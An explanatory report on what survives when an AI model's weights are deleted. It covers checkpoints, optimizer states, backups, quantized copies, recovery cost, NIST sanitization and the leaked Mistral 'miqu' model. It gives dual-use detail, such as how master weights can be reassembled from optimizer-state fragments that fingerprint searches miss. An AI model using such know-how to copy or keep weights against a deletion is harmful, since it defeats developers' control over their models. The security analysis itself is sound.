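# What survives when an AI model's weights are deleted, and what could be rebuilt from it

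## What a training run leaves behind and what counts as rebuilding the model

A large AI model like those behind today's chatbots consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which hold nearly everything the model can do. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Destroying the weights should therefore be enough to destroy the model.

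A training run saves snapshots of the model along the way, and the developer later makes backups and customer, compressed and specialised versions. Deleting the final weights, meaning the finished version of the model that someone chose or was told to delete, leaves all these files in place. Whoever is responsible for making the deletion effective needs to know how much of the model a thief or an insider could recover from them, and what that would cost.

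Price matters because training a model is expensive, while copying the resulting file costs next to nothing. *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, compares AI models to books and television shows, which take vast resources to produce but cost far less to copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organization RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

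### How a large model is made

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (about four tokens to three English words). In pre-training, the model is given trillions of tokens and predicts each next token from the ones before it. After each batch of text, the training algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. A shorter stage usually follows, using selected data with a large share of mathematics, code and long documents. The result is the base model, which can continue a text but has had little training in answering requests.

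*Olmo 3* (2025) documents an openly published model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Pre-training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A middle stage used 100 billion more, and training on long documents used another 50 billion for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger. The two later stages made up about 3 percent of the larger model's tokens.

Post-training turns a base model into the finished one through several stages, including reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for good results). Each stage can leave a complete set of weights. For one small model of the previous OLMo generation, *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists five sets that anyone can download: the base model, a version trained on example answers, one tuned on preferences between answers, one after reinforcement learning, and the final release. A closed developer presumably has a similar, and probably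 longer, series on its own disks.

A checkpoint is a saved snapshot of a model during or after training, and an intermediate checkpoint is one saved before training ends. Developers save checkpoints so they can restart from an earlier point when a machine fails or a run goes wrong. Restarting cleanly takes more than the weights. The training algorithm also keeps an optimizer state, which is a set of extra numbers for each weight, such as a running average of its recent changes. It also keeps master weights, a higher-precision copy that can register changes too small for the working copy. Developers often save the optimizer state and master weights together.

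A checkpoint can serve as the starting point for the next project as well as a backup, which gives people another reason to keep it. In *ArchSpace* (2026), a study of model designs, each long-document training run restores both the model and the optimizer state from a chosen pre-training checkpoint, then trains on about 10 billion more tokens.

### One invented model and its files

Take an invented model with 400 billion weights (also called parameters) and 15 trillion training tokens. The figures that follow are arithmetic on those two numbers and describe no real system. The usual rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token, two for making the prediction and four for working out the corrections:

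6 × (4 × 10¹¹ parameters) × (1.5 × 10¹³ tokens) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

Suppose that one AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A single chip would then take about 2,850 years, and a cluster of 10,000 would take about 104 days. This is the right order of magnitude for a large model, as RAND estimates that GPT-4 took thousands of chip-years. The rule leaves out failed runs, preliminary experiments and most of post-training, so the actual compute required is higher.

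The files are small by comparison.

- The weights, at 2 bytes each, take 800 GB.
- A full training state, at 14 bytes per parameter for the working weights, master weights and optimizer state together, takes 5.6 TB.
- A quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs more cheaply, takes 200 GB at 4 bits per weight.

RAND counts the size of frontier models (the most capable of their day) as a help to the defender, since a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice on a network. That is true of networks, but the full training state of the invented model fits on one ordinary hard disk, and the 4-bit copy fits on a memory stick. A hundred full training states from one run would fill 560 TB, which gives the developer a reason to keep only a few.

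Further files appear once the model is in use. A fine-tuned derivative is an existing model trained further for a narrower purpose, and it normally has as many weights as its parent. An adapter does the same job with much less storage. In the common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the original weights stay frozen and training produces two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as the original weight matrix and is added to it. For a square matrix with 16,384 rows, an adapter of rank 16 needs 2 × 16 × 16,384 numbers, or 1/512 as many as the original. At that ratio, an adapter for the whole invented model would take about 1.6 GB. The developer can store the adapter separately or merge it into the weights, which produces a model that looks like any other fine-tuned derivative.

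Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student can be much smaller than the teacher and doesn't have to contain any of its weights.

RAND distinguishes five environments in which a model needs protection: training, research, internal use, public access through an online interface, and installations that another organization runs on its own premises. What a training run leaves behind is spread across all five. The table shows common practice, but individual companies will differ.

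| Leftover | What it is | Where it usually sits | Who can normally reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backups of the final weights | Exact copies, 800 GB each | Backup storage, often at a second site | Storage and infrastructure administrators |
| Full training states | Weights, master weights and optimizer state from one moment, 5.6 TB each | Storage beside the training cluster; archives for older ones | Training team, cluster administrators |
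| Intermediate checkpoints | Weights alone from before the end of training, 800 GB each | Cluster storage, research storage | Training and research staff |
| Base model and earlier post-training versions | Complete models from earlier stages, 800 GB each | Research storage | Post-training and evaluation teams |
| Serving copies | The final weights, arranged for fast running | Servers of the developer or its cloud partner | Serving engineers, some cloud operators; customers get outputs only |
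| Quantized copies | The final weights at lower precision, 200 GB at 4 bits | Serving and test machines, installations at other organizations | Serving engineers; the host's administrators |
| Researchers' working copies | Any of the above, made for an experiment | Research servers | The researcher, the team, system administrators |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | Complete models with a narrower purpose | Product teams' storage, customer deployments | Product teams, sometimes partners |
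| Adapters | Small sets of changes, perhaps 1 or 2 GB | Beside the serving copy, or in experiment folders | Product and research teams |
| Distilled students | Separate models trained on the deleted model's outputs | Product servers; public sites, if released | Product teams, or anyone |
| Stored outputs | Answers, test transcripts, synthetic training text | Logs, data stores, customers' own records | Data and evaluation teams, customers |
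| Training data | The text and other material that the model learned from | Data stores, with much of the raw material on the public web | Data teams, outside suppliers |
| Code, settings and run logs | The recipe | Code repositories, internal documents | Most technical staff |
| Staff knowledge | What worked and what failed | People's heads | The staff, and their next employers |

### Withheld models and advice on limiting copies

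This matters little for a model whose weights are already public, since, as RAND remarks, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies of it. But if the developer has trained a model and withheld it, perhaps because its capabilities looked too dangerous, deletion could still succeed if it reached every copy that counts.

A missed copy is serious because a thief could use the weights without the compute, data and methods needed to reproduce them. According to RAND, the thief would need only the architecture, which they might infer from the structure of the weights, and the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024. The stolen copy would also come without the developer's monitoring and usage rules.

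RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" among its 38 routes to stolen weights. Its examples are similar to the entries in the upper half of the table, and include backups, research teams' local copies, training checkpoints, and copies a researcher meant to be temporary. Sometimes nobody knows that the copy exists. The precedents come from ordinary data security. Attackers got into Uber's user data through backups that were less well protected than the main system, and several companies have sold or thrown out hard drives without properly destroying the data on them.

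The advice on copies gets stricter over five security levels, from protection against amateurs (Level 1) to protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states (Level 5). At Level 2, the organization keeps the weights on servers and never on laptops. Researchers may still make copies that no one tracks centrally, but the organization must either block copies that break its rules or regularly search its network for them. Level 3, which is meant to stop insiders among others, restricts the weights to a small number of centrally managed locations. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new copy, and no more than 20 people are able to make one. Level 4 adds physical limits, such as cables too slow to send out more than 5 percent of the weights' size in a year.

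For the invented 800 GB model, a limit of 5 percent a year is 40 GB. RAND recommends assuming that a model's useful size is at most a tenth of its actual size, because 4-bit copies perform decently and part of a model may be dangerous on its own. That assumption lowers the limit to at most 4 GB a year.

Experts disagree about how much of this is practical. Some of those RAND interviewed said weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging models and studying their internals fails the Level 3 test because it needs full access to the weights, and ordinary research also makes copies of them. Even a strict policy can leave weights within reach of more than one company's servers and administrators. In October 2023 OpenAI said that it did not distribute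 unreleased weights outside OpenAI and Microsoft, according to a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed successor. It puts the weights in isolated enclaves, each inside one building, requires two authorized people for operations on them, and sends any large transfer between enclaves by encrypted physical media. Because someone has to carry a drive, the list of copies should be short and easy to check. According to the draft, however, the transfer rule may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

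It also leaves a gap that matters for deletion. The strictest controls apply to "covered models", which are models that pass a capability threshold the organization sets. Whether a checkpoint from 80 percent through training counts as covered therefore depends on where the organization set the threshold and whether anyone tested the checkpoint.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities for running trained models, which would protect serving copies but not the archives of a training cluster. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank what the field should do. Tamper-resistant hardware for holding weights ranked eighth in importance, and deletion was not in the top ten. Nearly all of this advice is about preventing theft while a model is in use. Developers who follow it will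 find deletion easier later, mainly because they will know where the copies are.

### Three results that people call rebuilding

The most complete result is recovering the same weights, number for number. This takes no training, only a surviving copy or a calculation that reproduces the numbers exactly. The recovered model has everything the original had, including undiscovered flaws and any private text it had memorised. A developer that kept a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents) of the deleted file can check whether a file found later is identical.

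A close copy is a model whose weights started near the original's and which behaves almost like it after a little further training. Someone might make one from a late checkpoint or a compressed version. Its weights will not exactly match the original's, even with the same data in the same order, because thousands of chips add numbers in slightly different sequences. This produces different rounding errors, which grow as training proceeds. The difference usually doesn't matter to a thief, who wants the model's abilities, but a search for files with the original's fingerprint will miss a close copy.

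Someone may also train a new model of similar ability, using the same data and recipe, the deleted model's stored outputs, or only their own resources. The new model's weights have no particular relation to the old ones, and it may lack the original's quirks and memorised text. Whether this defeats the purpose of the deletion depends on why the old model was deleted. If the worry was that it could help to build a weapon, a new model with the same skill is just as bad. If the complaint was about someone's photographs in the training data, a new model trained without them may be acceptable, though what the law requires is a separate question.

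### Recovery cost

Recovery cost is the compute needed to get from a leftover to a stated level of the deleted model's capability, as a share of the original training compute. An exact backup has a recovery cost of zero. Suppose instead that the best surviving file of the invented model is a checkpoint from 14 trillion tokens, and that finishing the job takes the last trillion:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, or 6.7 percent of the original

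If 50 billion tokens of further training were enough, recovery would take 0.33 percent of the original training compute. This figure leaves out the price of data, salaries, and the failed attempts of a team that has never done this before, so it somewhat understates how hard recovery would be for a thief.

Recovery cost also depends on the date. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on protecting research know-how, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that trend continued, a rival starting from nothing could match the invented model with half the original compute after eight months and an eighth after two years. After about 19 months, a leftover with a recovery cost of 20 percent would save that rival no compute,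 unless the better methods also lowered the recovery cost. Deleting a model that others can catch up with therefore delays them only for a limited time.

The harder part of the definition is "a stated level of capability". Researchers mostly state it as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, but a model can lose an important skill with little change in its score. Suppose the original model answers 850 of 1,000 questions correctly, including all 20 that test the one skill that made it dangerous. A recovered version that has completely lost that skill still answers 830 correctly. Most readers would see the score fall from 85 to 83 percent and call the recovery nearly perfect.

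Small differences in accuracy matter more on long tasks. If mistakes are independent and any one of them causes the whole task to fail, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 100-step task in about 37 percent of attempts. At 98 percent per step it completes about 13 percent, so a one-point difference on short questions becomes a loss of almost two thirds of the successes on the long task.

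For someone trying to ensure that a deleted model can't be rebuilt, underestimating a leftover is more dangerous than overestimating it. A leftover may score badly because it was never trained to follow the test's format, or because it declines to answer, even though the ability is still in its weights and a little training would bring it out. A low score before that training is therefore weak evidence that the leftover is harmless.

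### An insider with one server, a rival with a cluster

The same file can be worth a great deal to one person and nothing to another, so it helps to fix two actors.

The insider is an employee, a contractor, or an intruder using an employee's account, who can copy files and run a model but cannot train one. On a rented server with eight of the chips assumed above, repeating the whole training run would take around 356 years, and a recovery that needed only 1 percent of that computing would still take three and a half years. Eight chips also lack the memory to hold the 5.6 TB that ordinary training of this model involves, so in practice the insider gets only the ability the stolen file already has.

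The rival developer has 10,000 such chips, its own data and engineers who have trained large models before. If recovery takes 1 percent of the original training compute, its cluster needs about a day, and at 10 percent it needs a week and a half. The rival could have built a comparable model anyway, in 104 days by the same arithmetic plus however long the research took, so a leftover saves it time and mistakes. It can also use leftovers that the insider cannot. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen weight file works at once, while a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with the compute, data and talent to carry it out.

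They add that a thief without those resources might sell the recipe to someone who has them. A thief might also sell a half-finished checkpoint, so that file has to be deleted even if it is useless on the insider's one server.

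## Saved training states and backups: the BLOOM checkpoints

BLOOM is a language model with 176 billion parameters. BigScience, an international research project that the AI company Hugging Face helped run, trained it in 2022 on a French public supercomputer. Anyone can download the weights, so no one can delete BLOOM anymore. It is a good case to study because its builders described their files in unusual detail and published a complete training state.

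BigScience reports that BLOOM's weights take up 329 GB and the full checkpoint, which includes the optimizer state, takes up 2.3 TB, about seven times as much. All the extra data is there to let training continue, but a third of it is another copy of the weights.

### Fourteen bytes per parameter

BigScience trained BLOOM in mixed precision, doing most of the arithmetic in bf16, a format that takes 2 bytes per number, and keeping the running totals in fp32, which takes 4. Both formats can express very large and very small numbers, but bf16 keeps only two or three significant digits, while fp32 keeps about seven.

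The chips compute with working weights in bf16. According to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, the training algorithm always updates the fp32 master copy and then converts it to 16 bits for the next step. Without the fp32 copy, small updates could be lost to rounding. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and each training step should add 0.0001. The next bf16 number above 0.5 is about 0.5039, so adding 0.0001 and rounding gives 0.5 again, however many times this is repeated. The fp32 weight does change, and after 20 steps it reaches 0.502. That is closer to 0.5039 than to 0.5, so the working weight becomes 0.5039.

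Adam, the usual training algorithm for large models, keeps two more fp32 numbers for each weight. Both are running averages of the gradient, which measures how strongly, and in which direction, a small change in that weight would affect the error on the current batch of text. If g is the current gradient, one step of Adam is roughly:

m ← 0.9 × m + 0.1 × g

v ← b × v + (1 − b) × g²

weight ← weight − learning rate × m / √v

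Here m averages the recent gradients and v averages their squares. Developers often set the decay b between 0.95 and 0.999. Dividing by √v makes the steps smaller for weights whose gradients are usually large.

BLOOM has exactly 176,247,271,424 parameters, according to its model card as reproduced in *Stronger Together* (2023). The sizes follow by multiplication:

| Part of the training state | Bytes per parameter | Total for BLOOM |
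|---|---|---|
| Working weights (bf16) | 2 | 352 GB |
| Master weights (fp32) | 4 | 705 GB |
| Average of gradients, m (fp32) | 4 | 705 GB |
| Average of squared gradients, v (fp32) | 4 | 705 GB |
| Whole state | 14 | 2,467 GB |

*FastPersist* (2024), a study of faster checkpointing, gives the same 14 bytes as the general rule for large models trained this way.

The totals are higher than BigScience's because the units differ. A gigabyte in the table is 10⁹ bytes, while many file tools use 2³⁰ bytes, about 7 percent more. In the larger units, the working weights come to 328.3 GB, or BigScience's 329 when rounded up, and the whole state comes to 2.24 TB, a little less than BigScience's 2.3.

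The published copy, BigScience's *bloom-optimizer-states*, takes up 2.51 TB (decimal), 43 GB more than predicted in the table. The extra is probably a second copy of the master weights and averages for the embedding, the part of the model that turns tokens into lists of numbers. Hugging Face notes that the engineers assigned both the first and the last of BLOOM's 72 pipeline layers to the embedding. The embedding has 3.6 billion parameters, and at 12 bytes per parameter, one copy of its master weights and averages takes up 43 GB.

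Other developers save different sets. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the checkpoint state of a 70-billion-parameter model during post-training at about 840 GB. That is 12 bytes per parameter, for the master weights and the two averages. The working weights are left out, but nothing is lost, because software can recreate them by rounding the master weights. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) reports using a newer algorithm called Muon for much of the model. Muon keeps one average where Adam keeps two, which in the same number formats would reduce the state to about 10 bytes per parameter.

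### Deleting the file called "weights"

If someone deletes BLOOM's 352 GB of working weights but leaves the rest of the training state, the model still exists. The remaining state includes the master weights, which are the same model in higher precision, and rounding them reproduces the deleted weights exactly.

The usual layout of the files makes this mistake easy. *LLMTailor* (2026) reports that the software typically writes the weights as one consolidated file, ready to run, while each chip writes its own piece of the optimizer state. BLOOM's engineers used ZeRO, a method that spares each chip from holding everything, but only its first stage, which divides just the optimizer state, according to *BLOOM* (2022), the project's main paper. Divided equally among 384 chips, the master weights and averages come to about 5.5 GB per piece. A folder like this contains one obvious model file and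 hundreds of fragments that look like leftover technical files.

The fragments hold the master weights. *Model Checkpointing*, part of the documentation for DeepSpeed, the Microsoft library that BLOOM's engineers used, describes routines that extract the fp32 weights from the saved optimizer states and merge them into one file. That file works without DeepSpeed, and the documentation suggests sharing it on a public model site as one use. The description covers ZeRO stages 2 and 3, and BLOOM used stage 1, but the same principle applies because every stage splits the optimizer state and, as DeepSpeed also notes, each process has to save its own master weights. Reassembling the weights means putting the pieces in the right order and takes no training.

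Developers leave the pieces apart because, according to *Universal Checkpointing* (2024), merging them during a run would slow training unacceptably. The system it describes converts the pieces afterwards into three files for each named part of the model, one for the fp32 weights and one for each of the two averages. In that layout a person can at least see which files contain the model.

Even people close to BLOOM misjudged what a folder of optimizer states contained. In a discussion titled *Update README.md*, ybelkada, a Hugging Face employee, proposed replacing a link because the old one supposedly led only to optimizer states. Another participant asked whether that repository already contained the full weights, which it did. Someone replied, "I didn't dare to try to clone 2.3TB just to check." Someone carrying out a deletion order has the same difficulty when an archive is large and its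 folder name is misleading.

A search for the deleted file's fingerprint would miss these fragments, because none of them matches it. Incremental checkpoints are even harder to recognise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* lists a method that saves only the parameters that changed, which takes 5 to 20 GB per save for a 70-billion-parameter model. An old full state may look out of date, but it can be combined with every increment saved since to recover the latest version. Anyone deciding what to delete therefore needs to know which files depend on which.

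### What the two averages hold alone

If deleting both sets of BLOOM's weights left only the optimizer's running averages, 1.4 TB of data would survive, but almost none of it would help anyone rebuild the model.

The first average gives a gradient from k steps ago a weight of 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ. The last ten steps make up 65 percent of the total and the last 44 make up 99 percent. BigScience saved its published state at step 95,000, so this average covers about one two-thousandth of the training. The model's weights are the random numbers it started with plus the changes from all 95,000 steps, so they can't be calculated from the last few dozen gradients. The second average covers more steps, about 20 at a decay of 0.95 and 1,000 at 0.999, but squaring has removed the direction of each gradient.

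The averages can be used to calculate the final weights exactly only if the weights from one step earlier survive, because the averages and the training settings together determine the last step. Even then there would be little need to, since the earlier weights would be nearly the same as the final ones.

Each average has the same dimensions as the weights it belongs to, so together the averages reveal some of the model's design, including how many layers it had and how wide they were. The second average also gives a rough idea of which weights mattered most to the error, which might help someone who already had the model and wanted to shrink it. A deletion should still include the averages, if only because they are normally stored in the same files as the master weights, and erasing everything takes less work than separating them.

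If a thief instead has the weights without the averages and continues training, Adam starts both averages from zero. It corrects for this, so its first step moves every weight by the full learning rate based on a single batch. Later in a run, gradients from different batches partly cancel, so most steps are smaller. Restarting can make the model temporarily worse, so engineers commonly begin with a low learning rate and raise it gradually while the averages build up.

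Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much extra training a large model needs when it restarts without the saved averages, but the formulas suggest that it is little. If the thief wasted 1,000 steps, that would be 1.1 percent of the steps behind BLOOM's published state. A thief with only the bf16 weights also lacks the extra digits of the master copy, but the resulting error is at most 0.4 percent in each weight, and the model runs on the rounded numbers anyway. Fine-tuning normally starts with fresh averages, so restarting from weights alone is routine.

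A complete checkpoint lets a training run continue from where it stopped. *FastPersist* counts the position in the training data and the learning-rate schedule as parts of a checkpoint.

### Why copies multiply

Large training runs hold several copies of the model in memory even before anyone saves a checkpoint. BigScience trained BLOOM on 384 chips, and each copy of the model took up 48, so eight copies trained in parallel on different text and synchronised after every step.

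Saving a checkpoint adds copies in the servers' main memory. *Check-N-Run* (2020) describes a checkpointing system for recommendation models that pauses training while each server copies its part of the model from the chips into main memory. Training then resumes while separate processes write the snapshot to storage. With 128 chips, the pause lasted under seven seconds. BLOOM's servers had room for such copies. Each had 512 GB of main memory, and the full state divided equally among 48 servers is about 51 GB per server.

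Copies of the model in memory disappear when the power goes off. Until then, the next scheduled save can undo a deletion by writing the model to disk again. Anyone deleting a model therefore has to first stop any jobs that are training or using it.

Faster saving also leads to more frequent saving. For a 70-billion-parameter model, *The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives a pause of 30 to 60 seconds for a simple save and under one second for a background save. A standard rule of thumb in supercomputing sets the best interval between saves at √(2 × save time × average time between failures). With one failure a day, a 60-second pause gives an interval of 54 minutes, and a one-second pause gives about 7 minutes, or about 200 saves a day. The developers on the AMD platform report that their method cut checkpoint time more than tenfold and that they used the gain to save more often.

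Training runs delete most of these snapshots as newer ones replace them. But ordinary deletion usually just marks the space as free, and the old data stays on the disk until something overwrites it. A run that keeps only its five latest states may have left parts of many earlier ones on the disk.

Storage systems then make copies of their own. Google Cloud (2024) describes keeping redundant copies locally, regionally or even globally, depending on the customer's settings, and moving data automatically between facilities when equipment or networks have trouble. Separate backup systems take daily, weekly and monthly snapshots. A deletion request has to work its way through all of this, and Google publishes a timetable. Take a request made on 1 January:

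- By 2 January, Google aims to have marked the data for deletion.
- Until 31 January, a recovery period may apply, in case the deletion was a mistake.
- By about the start of March, the data has generally gone from the active systems.
- By 30 June, 180 days after the request, it has also gone from the backups.

These are Google's general terms for customer data, and other providers have their own. The timetable covers only what the customer asked Google to delete, so a second copy that an engineer made in another project, or with another provider, needs its own request. An insider with the right permissions may be able to reverse the deletion during the recovery period, so the developer should withdraw those permissions before requesting deletion.

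Retention rules can temporarily forbid deletion. US federal agencies may destroy federal records only through set procedures, and a company in a lawsuit may have to preserve anything that could serve as evidence. An organization bound by such a rule can at most restrict access to a file it would otherwise erase.

### Weights that a developer promises to keep

Some long-term copies exist because a developer has promised to keep them. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models "deployed for significant internal use", for at least as long as the company exists. It said it wanted to be able to make past models available again, and it called the step small and low-cost. The low cost is plausible, since a disk holding a few terabytes costs very little compared with the chips needed to keep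 an old model running for customers.

In 2026, after retiring Claude Opus 3 on January 5, Anthropic restated its commitment to preserve model weights in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. According to The Decoder, the company made an exception by keeping Opus 3 available after its retirement, and did not promise to do the same for future models. The exception concerns access, so the commitment to preserve weights still covers the other models.

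The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed the decision but worried that the promise would last only as long as the company. He suggested arranging for others to take over the weights if the company ceased to exist. Such an arrangement would worry someone planning a deletion, because it gives another organization a copy of the weights, or at least a right to one.

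The clause about internal use matters most here because a developer might withhold a model from the public as too dangerous and still let its own staff use it heavily. Under Anthropic's wording, such a model qualifies for preservation. To delete it later, Anthropic would have to find the files and also break or amend a public promise.

### Erasing the disk or destroying the key

In September 2025 the US standards agency NIST replaced its 2014 guide to erasing storage with Special Publication 800-88 Revision 2, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025). Sanitization here means making the data on a device infeasible to recover for a given level of effort. In the public draft of July 2025, Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish three methods by the attacker they defeat:

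- *Clear* overwrites every location that a user can address, which stops someone working with ordinary software.
- *Purge* stops an attacker with the best laboratory equipment and can leave the device usable.
- *Destroy* also stops the laboratory, and nobody can store anything on the device afterwards.

Overwriting works less well on flash drives, the fast storage in most modern servers. A flash drive has spare cells and spreads data across its cells to avoid wearing out any one. When software overwrites a file, the drive may put the new data in different cells and leave the old data where it was. The draft describes a drive with 1,024 GB of physical capacity, of which the user can reach 900 GB. The other 124 GB can hold old data that no overwriting command reaches. A 4-bit copy of BLOOM, at 88 GB, would fit in that space, though the spare cells are more likely to hold scattered pieces of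 many files than one whole model. Drives may offer a special command that covers all the cells, but the owner has to trust that the manufacturer built it correctly.

Erasing one model from a shared drive is also hard to verify. Parts of a file may be in areas the drive has set aside as faulty, and the special commands usually work on whole devices. Chandramouli and Hibbard therefore prefer sanitizing the whole device where possible. A developer whose checkpoint storage serves twenty projects would first have to move the other nineteen projects' data. In rented cloud storage, the customer cannot reach the physical drives, so cryptographic erasure may be the only workable form of purging, according to the draft.

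In cryptographic erasure, the owner encrypts the data before storing it and later destroys only the key. A common type of key is 32 bytes long, so erasing 32 bytes can make all 2.5 TB of BLOOM's training state unreadable, typically in a fraction of a second. Any backup copied in encrypted form also becomes unreadable, even if nobody has listed it or it is on a tape in another country. Google Cloud Storage uses this technique, so data there can become unrecoverable well before the last backup expires.

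The method removes only those copies that were always encrypted under the destroyed key. Imagine a training state on a cluster disk under key A. Once a week the backup software decrypts it, encrypts it again under key B and sends it off-site. A researcher has also exported the working weights to a test server with no encryption. Destroying key A makes the cluster copy unreadable and leaves the other two exactly as they were. A model also has to be decrypted in order to run, so everyone who runs it is in a position to create a copy of this kind. (Copies on customers' and cloud hosts' machines are a subject of their own.)

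The NIST draft rules out cryptographic erasure if sensitive data was stored before encryption was turned on, or if nobody knows whether it was. It also requires destroying every copy of the key, including backups and copies held by third parties. According to NIST's announcement, the final version extends the guidance on cryptographic erasure and clarifies when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable. It leaves the details of other techniques to outside standards.

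The requirement about keys is hard to reconcile with a promise to preserve the weights. A company that wants its weights readable in thirty years needs spare keys in several safe places, and every spare key makes a later erasure harder to prove. Even without spare keys, cryptographic erasure is difficult to prove because the encrypted data is still on the disk. An inspector can check an overwritten disk for leftovers, but after cryptographic erasure has to rely on records of where the keys were and who destroyed them. A developer that may one day have to delete a model should give that model its own key and log every copy of it. The key should be in place before the first checkpoint reaches a disk, because encryption added later is too late for the data already on the drives.

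### Recovery cost for the insider and the rival

The recovery cost is zero for both actors if an exact backup or a complete training state survives. It is also zero if only the fragments with the master weights survive, because these just need to be sorted and rounded. The master weights of the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model take up 1.6 TB, which an ordinary hard disk can read at 200 MB a second in a little over two hours.

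The insider gains a working model and has no use for the rest of the saved training state. BLOOM's 352 GB of working weights fit into the 640 GB of chip memory in one of the servers that trained it. The invented model's 800 GB would not fit, so the insider would need newer chips with more memory or a compressed copy of the weights. The insider may also be able to reduce the full 5.6 TB to 800 GB or less before taking anything out.

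The averages and settings have some value to the rival because they let it resume the run and train the model further. It doesn't need an identical cluster, because *Universal Checkpointing* was designed to let training continue on a different arrangement of chips. With only the weights, the rival can still use the same model, and it loses perhaps about 1% of the original compute if it restarts general training.

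If only the averages survive, or only encrypted files with no surviving key, rebuilding the model would take about as much computing as the original training. BLOOM took roughly a million chip-hours to train. That would take 14 years on the insider's eight chips of the same type, or about four days on the rival's 10,000 if they ran in parallel with no loss of efficiency. The rival would also need the training data and people to run the chips. If either of them found a forgotten copy of the key, they could recover the model from the encrypted files without retraining.

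## Serving and compressed copies: the 2024 leak of a Mistral model

Around 28 January 2024, a user named Miqu Dev posted miqu-1-70b, a language model with about 70 billion parameters, on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for public download. An anonymous user linked to it on the message board 4chan the same day. People who tried the model found it surprisingly good, and on one benchmark it came close to GPT-4, then the strongest model available. Users didn't know who had trained it. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* describes speculation that "miqu" was short for "Mistral quantized", because the model expected prompts in the same format as models from Mistral, a French AI company.

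Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed on X that the model was his company's and said "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it. The leaked version was quantized and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can identify a copy. To start working quickly with a few selected customers, Mistral had trained the model from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had already made public.

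The customer had received this serving copy legitimately, and Mistral relied on the customer's staff to keep it private. After the leak, Mistral apparently had no plans to have the files removed, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Mensch only left a note on the page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". Removing the files would have achieved little, because other users had already downloaded the model and were converting it back to a standard format.

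### From 5 bits back to 16

In *miqu-1-70b*, miqudev offered three versions for download, labelled 5-bit (48.8 GB), 4-bit (41.4 GB) and 2-bit (25.5 GB). The same model takes about 138 GB at 16 bits per weight. The three files actually average 5.7, 4.8 and 3.0 bits per weight, because such files also store scaling factors and keep some parts of the model at higher precision.

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a few evenly spaced values. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, give the usual formula for the spacing, where b is the number of bits:

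step = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2ᵇ − 1)

The software normally works this out separately for small groups of weights, such as 128 at a time. Suppose the weights in one group run from −0.300 to 0.450. With 4 bits there are 16 possible codes, from 0 to 15, and the step is 0.750 / 15 = 0.05. Five weights from the group would fare like this:

| Original weight | Code stored | Value read back | Error |
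|---|---|---|---|
| −0.300 | 0 | −0.300 | 0 |
| −0.112 | 4 | −0.100 | +0.012 |
| 0.023 | 6 | 0.000 | −0.023 |
| 0.187 | 10 | 0.200 | +0.013 |
| 0.450 | 15 | 0.450 | 0 |

With 8 bits there are 256 codes and the step is about 0.003, so 0.023 comes back as 0.0235.

Converting the 4-bit file back to 16 bits means writing out the third column in a 16-bit format. The file grows to nearly four times its size but contains no more information. The weight that was 0.023 is now 0.000, as is every other weight in the group that started between −0.025 and 0.025, and no calculation on the file alone can tell them apart.

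People convert models anyway because ordinary training needs the finer format. As with BLOOM's working weights, tiny updates would otherwise be lost to rounding. After conversion, the weights can take values between the old steps. Further training won't restore original values such as 0.023, but it can improve the model's behaviour by adjusting many weights together until their errors partly cancel out.

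Within days of the leak, Hugging Face user 152334H published a 16-bit conversion of the 5-bit file, along with a test of how well the two matched. Given the same prompt, both versions produced the same first 22 words and then diverged, though both stayed fluent and on topic. The converted copy scored 75.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects where guessing earns 25 percent. Outsiders had no original to compare it with, so they could not tell how much the lost precision had hurt performance. In the discussion under Mensch's note on Hugging Face, *Might consider attribution*, one user said the original 16-bit weights would be better than converted ones, and another replied that people could still train on the conversion.

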